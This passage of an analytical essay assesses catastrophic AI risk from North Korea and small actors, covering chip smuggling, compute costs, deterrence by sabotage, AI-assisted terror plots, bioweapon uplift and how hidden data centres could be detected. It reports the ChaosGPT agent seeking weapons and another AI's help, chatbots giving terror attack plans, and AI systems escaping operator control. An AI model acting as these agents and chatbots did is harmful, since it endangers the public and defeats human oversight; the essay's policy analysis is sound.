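North Korea can't spend all of this. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency platforms had frozen $2.7 billion by 12 November. Later that month, the US Department of Justice announced steps to take permanent possession of over $1.1 billion (*United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). About $3.6 billion remained unfrozen in mid-November, and the thieves were still laundering it. They will lose some of it to middlemen and perhaps to further seizures.

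North Korea once stole roughly as much cryptocurrency in one night as in all its earlier thefts. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that the country stole over $6.7 billion in the past decade. A rival firm, TRM Labs, counted over $6 billion between 2017 and April 2026, including $577 million in the first four months of 2026, according to The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026). All of that $577 million came from two attacks. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* explains that the country's best teams carry out a few carefully chosen operations a year. The income is therefore irregular, which makes long projects hard to plan, but a single successful theft can pay for one.

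The government also earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. Kim and Reddy (2026) write in *How North Korea turned its tech talent into a global money-making machine* that these workers have infiltrated some of the world's biggest companies and earned millions for the nuclear programme. That is far less than the Binance theft brought in. All this money must also fund missiles, warheads and the army, which leaves less for AI. Iran has less need to steal, because even under sanctions its oil has brought in tens of billions of dollars a year.

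### A billion-dollar cluster

Suppose North Korea spent $1 billion on computing, which is a little over a quarter of the Binance money that nobody had frozen. Assume that each accelerator, meaning a data-centre chip for AI, costs $40,000 once installed. The money then buys 25,000 of them. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster needs

25,000 × 1.4 kW = 35,000 kW = 35 megawatts.

The power figure is realistic. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and cooling adds to that. The price is probably too low for a country under sanctions. Sellers have typically asked $25,000 to $40,000 for an H100, not including the server, the cables, the building and the smuggler's fee. If the cost were twice as high, the same billion dollars would buy 12,500 chips.

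The table assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the rate used earlier for a data-centre chip. The last row is for the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, if it were filled with the same kind of chip. Epoch AI estimated that the centre's computers had 946 megawatts of power.

| Cluster | Chips | Power in megawatts | Time to repeat GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
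| $100 million | 2,500 | 3.5 | 231 days |
| $1 billion at twice the assumed price | 12,500 | 17.5 | 46 days |
| $1 billion | 25,000 | 35 | 23 days |
| $27 billion | 676,000 | 946 | 21 hours |

In 90 days the 25,000 chips could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, four times as many as GPT-4's training took. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a developer using newer methods would get a much better model from the same amount of computation.

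The largest data centre has about 27 times the power of the North Korean cluster, which would need almost seven years to match three months of training there. But the state could also wait for better algorithms. If the training compute for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cluster could train an equally capable model in three months after a wait of 1.8 years. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han measured, the wait would be 5.1 years. Both figures assume that North Korea learns the new methods as soon as the leading companies do, which is unlikely.

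The cluster looks more dangerous if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI. At the estimate of 3 × 10²³ operations, its 25,000 chips could carry out a human lifetime of learning in about eight hours. A hundred attempts of that size to find the right algorithm would take five weeks. Even at Cannell's highest estimate, 10²⁶ operations, a lifetime of learning would take less than four months. A state with this cluster would have enough computing power to search for the algorithm, but coming up with the right idea would still be difficult.

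### Electricity

South Korean estimates put North Korea's electricity generation at roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 2,900 megawatts. The cluster would use a little over 1 per cent of that. Blackouts are common, but the government keeps its weapons factories running and could do the same for a data centre.

A 946-megawatt data centre would take a third of North Korea's electricity, and its chips would cost $27 billion, close to a year of the country's economic output. Iran generates about 15 times as much electricity, so the same data centre would use only around 2 per cent of its supply. But Iran has power shortages, which led its government to temporarily ban bitcoin mining in 2021. A lack of electricity would stop North Korea from matching the largest data centres, but it wouldn't stop either country from building the smaller cluster.

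### Getting the chips

Neither country can make advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes how few companies can. Nvidia dominates AI chip design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A rogue state must therefore import its chips, but US export controls forbid companies from selling them to such a state.

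Most of the evidence about smuggling concerns China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade, and prosecutors see only the cases they catch. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips, or 16 per cent of the imagined cluster.

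If the middle estimate is roughly right, 25,000 chips is less than a fifth of what smugglers moved in one year. Some 16 large shipping containers could carry them, since they would fill 3,125 eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or about 400 tonnes in total. North Korea already smuggles bulkier cargo, such as coal and oil, by the shipload.

But North Korea may not be able to get as many chips as China. Smugglers supply China because it has rich technology companies with data centres, engineers and plausible reasons to buy servers. A North Korean agent would have to outbid those companies for scarce chips, then get them across another border. Sellers would also risk much heavier punishment for supplying North Korea, and Chinese officials might object to a neighbour acquiring a large AI cluster. A few thousand chips over several years seems quite plausible, but getting 25,000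 of the same type within a year would be very hard.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this harder by treating AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, owners would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip can also work out its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, by measuring how long signals take to travel to known landmarks, and shut down if it is in a forbidden country. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from North Korea, but perhaps not the North Korean city of Sinuiju from the Chinese city of Dandong, just across the river. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still function, but not to work perfectly.

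A government could avoid importing chips by renting them abroad. At the 2025 price given earlier, $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, the 90-day run would cost about $52 million instead of $1 billion. The state would need a front company that could pass the hosting firm's checks, and its IT workers have a lot of experience with false identities. But the hosting firm could cut off access at any time, and investigators could seize the machines with the model still on them.

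### People, data and secrecy

Training a large model takes engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together for months and recognise when a run is going wrong. North Korea has very good hackers and programmers, but their skills only partly overlap with those of such engineers. It is looking to Russia for help. In October 2026, the two countries' education chiefs agreed to expand AI exchanges (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*). These exchanges could slowly train a generation of researchers. A shipment of Russian chips would help much sooner, but Russia is also under sanctions and short of chips.

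Iran has more experts than North Korea, and many of them work abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher at a US company who visits an adversarial country and faces pressure to reveal confidential ideas before being allowed to leave. This could happen to an Iranian engineer with family in Tehran. Few North Koreans hold such jobs openly, so their government would have to rely on impostors and hackers.

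Data is a much smaller problem. Anyone with an internet connection can copy public text collections, and state hackers have a connection even if most of the population doesn't. A state can teach its model hacking skills by having it practise in controlled environments, as Z.ai did.

Secrecy is easier for a state in some ways. North Korea has no free press and controls where foreigners can go. But its engineers can't openly ask colleagues abroad for help or hire specialists from other companies, and each additional supplier might reveal the project.

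Of these inputs, chips would limit North Korea most in training a leading model, and experienced people would probably come second. Hardly anything prevents it from getting a capable hacking model, since one server can run GLM-5.3 and a hundred servers would cost about $32 million at the price assumed here. The state also has full-time staff who can carry out the rest of the attack without fear of arrest at home, which a criminal gang usually lacks. A cheap downloaded model may therefore be more dangerous in its hands than an expensive model it trained badly.

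### How far the nuclear comparison holds

North Korea shows that a poor and isolated country can get nuclear weapons, the most closely guarded weapons in the world. In the 1980s it couldn't enrich uranium, the hardest step in making a bomb, so it built a reactor at Yongbyon that runs on natural uranium, which the country can mine for itself, and extracted plutonium from the used fuel. The reactor started up in 1986. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. By then it had also obtained enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

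Chip controls may be harder to get around than nuclear controls were. North Korea had its own uranium, but to make its own advanced chips it would have to master one of the most difficult manufacturing processes in the world. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so the state would have to keep smuggling in new ones, while plutonium remains usable for decades. The closest equivalent of the Yongbyon reactor would be a training method that worked well on ordinary hardware.

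The comparison with nuclear programmes fails for finished models, because a state can download a freely available model but not plutonium. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, other manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. The article adds that states have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips if freely available models are good enough for intelligence work, autonomous weapons and crime.

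Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that compute still determines how capable a model is. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and scores on standard tests. This supports using controls on compute to keep a rogue state from training a leading model, but such controls don't help against a model that someone else has already trained and published.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also points out that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This makes a state that stays two years behind somewhat less worrying, since its rivals will have better models for defence. Their lead is less reassuring if the danger comes from a fixed capability, such as designing a deadly virus.

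### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one power races to build superintelligence, it endangers everyone if it loses control of the system and can dominate its rivals if it keeps control. The rivals have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They can start with spying, then turn to hidden sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. If that doesn't work, they can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and then bomb the data centre. Each power knows that the others can do this, so none expects a race to superintelligence to succeed.

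Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM requires dangerous AI capabilities to be "restricted to rational actors". They consider rogue actors too unpredictable to deter reliably, so they want to deny them chips, stolen weights and access to dangerous models. But the security they propose for model weights would stop well-resourced terrorists, not the most capable states. North Korea's hackers fall somewhere between the two, and the Binance theft suggests that they are closer to the most capable states.

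A government doesn't have to be irrational to ignore the threat of sabotage. Suppose a regime values a successful project at V and pays C to build it. It believes there is a probability p that a rival will find and destroy the project, and expects a further punishment worth D if that happens. It will go ahead if

(1 − p) × V − C − p × D > 0.

With invented values of $5 billion for V and $1 billion for C, a regime that expects to lose only the project (D is zero) will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of discovery and destruction is at least 80 per cent. If it also expects $5 billion of further punishment, a 40 per cent chance is enough to deter it. But a regime that thinks it has hidden the project well might put the chance at 30 per cent and go ahead anyway. Even rivals that are good at finding such projects can't deter the regime unless it believes they are.

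A regime that misjudges the danger is harder still to deter. Suppose the project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, which would cost the regime $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, twice what success is worth, so a regime that knew this would abandon the project without any outside threat. One that believes the chance is zero sees no reason to stop. It may regard its system as an ordinary hacking tool and never realise that foreign governments would consider it worth attacking. North Korea's strict limits on its chatbot concern political speech at home. They suggest that its leaders dislike software they can't control, but the same leaders might give much more freedom to a system that steals money abroad.

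If the threat of sabotage doesn't deter a project, sabotage itself might still stop it. Saboteurs have reached isolated machines before, most famously with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. An intelligence service that controls one of the smugglers supplying the state can also sell it faulty chips.

Physical attack is much riskier. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but North Korea has them, so bombing a data centre there could start a nuclear war. The target would also be harder to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a leading AI project would take years longer and push its cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, but they are describing the world's largest supercomputer. A 35-megawatt cluster is far smaller, and North Korea has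 decades of experience building military sites underground.

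## How many actors there are and why one might do it

An isolated government is a single actor that other states can watch and threaten. Small actors are harder to deal with because there are so many of them. Thousands of groups could afford to rent a server and run a downloaded model, and no intelligence service has a list of them. Even if each group is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one will grows with the number of groups.

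### The argument from numbers

Suppose n actors each have a dangerous AI, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them get through the year without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 10,000 actors who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year, the combined chance is about 9.5 per cent a year and 63 per cent over ten years. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* makes the same argument without algebra, saying that potentially "all it would take is one" in a world of eight billion people.

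The formula is correct, but all it does is turn a guess about p into a guess about the total.

| Yearly probability for each of 10,000 actors | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody has measured p, and it is hard to see how anyone could. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't even list the possible catastrophes from frontier AI, let alone give each a probability. It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

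A period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety. If an event fails to happen in N trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/N. So if 10,000 actors had a dangerous AI for a year and nothing happened, the chance of any given actor causing a catastrophe in a year could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that level, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe in the following year would be 95 per cent.

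### What the formula leaves out

The actors aren't independent, because many of them would use the same model. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new open-weight model makes mass killing fairly easy, giving each of its 10,000 users a p of 1 in 1,000. Otherwise p is zero. The average p is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a catastrophe is now only about 1 per cent, whether over one year or ten. In the bad case, about ten actors would cause one in the first year alone, unless the earlier attacks left no targets for the later ones.

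Most people also lack the skill. A commenter on *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* guessed that 1 per cent of people would act malevolently if they had human-level AI, but that only a few hundred had a non-negligible chance of getting it. With the same p but 300 actors instead of 10,000, the ten-year chance falls from 63 per cent to 3 per cent. But the commenter was imagining someone who gets the system by theft or betrayal. If anyone could download it, n would be much larger.

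Another objection is that the first serious incident would change policy. Breaking Defense (2026) predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make heavy regulation more likely, including compulsory surveillance and limits on distributing models. But the formula gives the chance of at least one catastrophe, so a crackdown could lower that chance only if a smaller incident prompted it before the first catastrophe.

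Suppose such warnings happen ten times as often as catastrophes, and that the first one leads governments to remove the danger. A catastrophe then comes before any warning only one time in eleven, and the ten-year chance of a catastrophe falls from 63 per cent to about 9 per cent. If governments only halve the danger, the chance is still about 42 per cent. A complete fix seems unlikely once a model's weights are public, since nobody can recall the copies.

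*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed, and how severe the result is. It concludes that more wars between lesser powers would probably increase that harm, mainly by raising the success rate.

### Motives

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. They are part of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a world in which policing and global cooperation are unreliable and people have a wide range of motives. He calls a technology a "Type-1 vulnerability" if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, in such a world, the actions of these people make devastation extremely likely.

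Very few people may want to do as much harm as possible. Another commenter on *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* pointed out that a killer who wanted as many victims as possible would already have deadlier options than a mass shooting, yet very few people choose them. A third cited research on mass shooters, which usually finds a violent and traumatic background, a short crisis and easy access to guns, rather than an abstract wish to maximise suffering. Most terrorists want some political change, so they need the world to survive. The original poster replied that there is hardly any data on people who want to destroy the world, because almost nobody has had the chance.

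Other motives are much more common. In Bostrom's imagined world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, extortionists and people who just want to "see what would happen" also destroy cities. An extortionist needs the victim to survive and pay, but may have to build a real weapon to make the threat believable, and could then lose control of it. Someone who wants profit may give an AI too much freedom because supervision is expensive, as the four founders did with their money-making system. Others may run a dangerous system because they believe it is safe.

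None of these people belongs to the apocalyptic residual, because none would choose a catastrophe. They could cause one only by mistake, if their system did more than they intended. So n may be very small for misuse aimed at mass death, but for loss of control it is close to the number of people who have a capable enough system.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group of careful, well-meaning people can still make a bad decision if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can start a project that affects the rest. If each follows their own judgment, the project goes ahead more often than it should, because the most optimistic agent in effect decides for the group.

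Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would do one unit of harm overall. Each developer estimates the value of releasing it with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. About 16 per cent of developers will wrongly conclude that the release would do good. If only one developer has the system, the chance of release is 16 per cent. With five equally careful developers it is 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

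Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and Z.ai later published GLM-5.3. Z.ai may have been right to publish, but Anthropic could not make that decision for everyone by restricting its own model.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that the curse doesn't affect all agents equally, since those who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. A developer who notices that nineteen others have held back has good reason to doubt their own estimate. But this protects the world only if every developer reasons that way, and a small company working in private may not know that others have considered the question. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent. That may well be right for most inventions and disclosures, where society can correct a mistake, but being beneficial on average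 is not very reassuring if one of the mistakes is permanent.

### Four precedents

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but in case administrators faked the answer, he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until the machines became unusable. Morris had no wish to destroy anything, but by a rough estimate his worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Administrators got rid of it within days, partly because they could switch machines off.

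Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill many people, and it had trained scientists and a fortune that some estimates put at $1 billion. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they used a strain meant for animal vaccines and seem to have harmed nobody. In 1995 they released impure sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway by piercing plastic bags with sharpened umbrella tips. They killed 13 people and injured thousands. This is good evidence that money and intent aren't enough for killing on a large scale. But the anthrax attack failed partly because of the choice of strain, a mistake that a knowledgeable assistant might have caught.

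The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, show that the same person can have both the ability and the intent to do such harm. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and some experts still doubt his guilt.

In April 2023 somebody gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to recruit another AI model and posted threats on Twitter, with no effect. Its creator may have been joking, but this happened only weeks after the underlying software appeared, so it would be unwise to assume that nobody will try the same with a much better model.

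### Attacks with AI's help since 2025

On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to research explosives. In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the blast. Investigators said he had also consulted an AI chatbot about explosives. In August Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

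The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one recent case, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of using AI to plan a school attack.

The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions used AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviewing past missions. One faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for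 attack planning*. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that its use of AI remained conventional.

Chatbots' safeguards are a weak obstacle. The watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and 32 per cent produced usable information, DW reported. According to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office found in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable attack plans. But a viable plan is still some way from a successful attack, and some of this information may be easy to find without AI.

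All these attackers did things people had done before chatbots existed. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among its main uses. Broekaret and Clarke, who study the Islamic State's use of AI, also reject predictions of pandemonium, but they think AI is especially useful to scattered followers who plan attacks alone, because it makes preparation easier.

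### Predictions of a first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explained the reasoning in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A major event means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the main dangers to be cyber, biological and chemical attacks. He thinks the model involved will probably be open-weight or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

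That prediction is less bold than it sounds, because it excludes only well-safeguarded closed models, and after an attack people may well decide that the safeguards must have been poor. Casper's threshold of 50 deaths is also far below a global catastrophe. Bostrom's civilisational devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths, which is 24 million times as many. An attack that meets the Belfer Center's definition would be a tragedy and perhaps a useful warning, but it wouldn't show that small actors can devastate the world.

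The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project in 2025 on how malicious actors might get AI and whether existing arms control could stop them. In November 2026 it published Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, which describes a growing risk from malicious non-state actors using open-source AI. Lopez Conte argues that policy hasn't kept up with the technology.

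### Biological attack

A contagious disease is the clearest way for a small group to kill millions, because it spreads from person to person without the group's help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that an engineered pathogen is the greatest worry of almost all the AI leaders asked in private. It calls this scenario plausible but not likely.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. They put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if governments and companies carry on as they are. With sensible precautions, the figure is 12 per cent, according to Axios. These estimates don't apply directly to small actors. The "dangerous capabilities" category also covers AI systems that cause harm by themselves, and the experts counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe.

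In a narrower forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, the median expert gave a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent a year, or about 14 per cent over a decade, if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if models also had better safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

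Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out either no benefit or a fairly large one. The trial is the best evidence for the sceptics, but the models it used are now well over a year old. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes more recent tests in which chatbots gave biosecurity experts strikingly detailed suggestions for obtaining, assembling and releasing pathogens. The experts could recognise good advice, which novices often can't.

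### Whether intent and ability meet

The sceptics' main argument is that very few people want to cause mass death, very few could, and almost nobody is in both groups. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in a million has the intent and, independently, one in 100,000 has the ability. Among eight billion people, 8,000 would have the intent, but the expected number with both would be only 0.08. If AI raised the share with the ability to one in 100, the expected number would be 80. A world with no attacks of this kind so far could therefore become dangerous without anyone becoming more malicious.

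AI may also make it easier for a person in a violent crisis to make a biological weapon. Learning to do so normally takes years of patient study, which such a person rarely manages. If an AI assistant cuts the work to a few weeks, the person may finish before the crisis passes. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, call a cheap model that runs on local hardware "the perfect assistant" for a non-state group that wants such a weapon. They also cite OpenAI's more modest assessment of its own model, GPT-4, which was that the main risk came from saving users time by finding public information that is hard to locate.

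But besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and enough discipline not to get caught or killed while preparing. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian argues that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, easy access to materials across borders and practical know-how shared online. If so, controls on DNA orders and laboratories can still stop people who have an excellent AI model. A purely digital attack has fewer physical steps, so AI could provide more of what the attacker needs, though killing millions of people through computers would be much harder than stealing from them.

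The sceptics' argument also doesn't cover accidents, which require no intent. Morris disrupted the internet without meaning to. If a future AI system can escape its operator's control and do enormous damage, the risk depends on how many people run it carelessly, and that number is likely to be far greater than the number who want to end the world.

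## Whether a hidden project could be found and stopped

Someone with the intent and ability to cause a catastrophe can still fail if the authorities find the project in time. Their chance of finding it depends mostly on its size. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips is very hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a small city, but two servers in a rented office could easily go unnoticed. Monitoring could work well against anyone who needs a large data centre, but it would miss many smaller projects.

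### What gives a large project away

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty and list many ways to find secret data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe.

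Chips are the first thing to look for. A few companies make nearly all of them, so inspectors could count them at the factory and follow each one to its data centre. They could use sales records to find many of the chips sold before the counting began, but not smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken chips into China with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s.

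Electricity and heat are the next signs. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts, which requires a substation and large transmission lines. Such lines are visible even in public satellite images. Burying them takes a long time, and the digging would be visible too. The chips turn almost all this electricity into heat, which infrared cameras can detect from above.

Many people also have to know about a large project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centres. Anyone working on a hidden project of that size might reveal it. Satellites would not spot an underwater data centre, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal it too.

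Network traffic reveals the least about a hidden project because encryption hides the content of most internet traffic. An outsider can see roughly how much data moves between two places but not what it is for.

Most of these signs fade as a project shrinks. The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates with the power each cluster would need.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Use of satellite images | Deadline for registering under the treaty |
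|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 hours | high | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 28 hours | high | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 12 days | some | day 10 |
| 100 | 130 kilowatts | 4 months | none | day 100 |
| 16 | 21 kilowatts | 2 years | none | year 2 |
| 1 | 1.3 kilowatts | 32 years | none | never |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. The billion-dollar North Korean cluster imagined earlier, with 25,000 chips, is large enough to find. Putting it underground would hide the building, but the site would still need power and a way to get rid of more than 30 megawatts of heat. Sixteen chips use only about as much power as two or three home electric-car chargers.

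To stop a project that uses a large cluster, inspectors have to find it while it is still buying chips or putting up the building. With 10,000 chips, a project needs little more than a day to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors who discover it after training has begun may find that the model is already finished and has been copied somewhere else.

### Checking on data centres that governments declare

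Baker and colleagues ask how one government could trust another's account of its AI work. If a state declares its data centres and what each one does, other states have to check that the declared work happened as described and followed the agreed rules, that the data centres did nothing else, and that no undeclared data centres exist.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips to record what they do. Two use separate devices, either to read the data passing between chips or to measure things like power use. For example, if a site draws 25 megawatts but its declared work should need only 20, the operator has to explain the difference. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. A complete version of any one layer could expose a violation alone, so anyone cheating would have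 to get past all six.

None of the technical layers is ready. Today's chips have too many security holes, and governments would need to develop the monitoring devices and then install them on up to millions of chips. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but they depend on how many people a project needs and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues warn that projects may need fewer people as AI takes over engineering work. AI models already do far more of that work than they did at the time of that warning.

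All six layers are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues excluded smaller projects, partly because checking them could mean intruding on consumer hardware. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale, and they doubt that whistleblowers, interviews or spies would reliably help then, because so few people need to be involved.

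### The rules of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would cover smaller projects. It would start with the United States and China, then try to bring in every other country.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors agree beforehand |
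| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | free |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, used about three times the computation the treaty would allow, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The rule on clusters would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

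A member that suspected a secret site could request an inspection at short notice, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the council that approves them acts only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this weakness by having both countries gather their own intelligence on each other.

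States that refuse to join would get no AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent computing power inside member states, where inspectors would monitor how they used it. If such a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and visa bans, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort military strikes on its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member that leaves would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters, and accept that it might also become a target.

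These provisions are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they would have to work against a North Korea that now has nuclear weapons.

A treaty wouldn't bind criminals either. In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter asked how it would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has plenty of money and could hire AI researchers whom the treaty had put out of work. A member of MIRI's team replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, and that few people are able to build a frontier model. The reply is fairly convincing for large projects, but much less so for a project that needs a single server. Cartels have managed difficult engineering before, including building submarines to move cocaine, but unlike a submarine, a large AI project needs chips that only a few factories in the world can make.

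No government has agreed to anything like this treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist and offer the text as something to work towards.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on clusters works together with the limit on training. Suppose a small group owns 16 chips, the most it can have without registering. Each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and the group keeps them 40 per cent busy. In a year they perform

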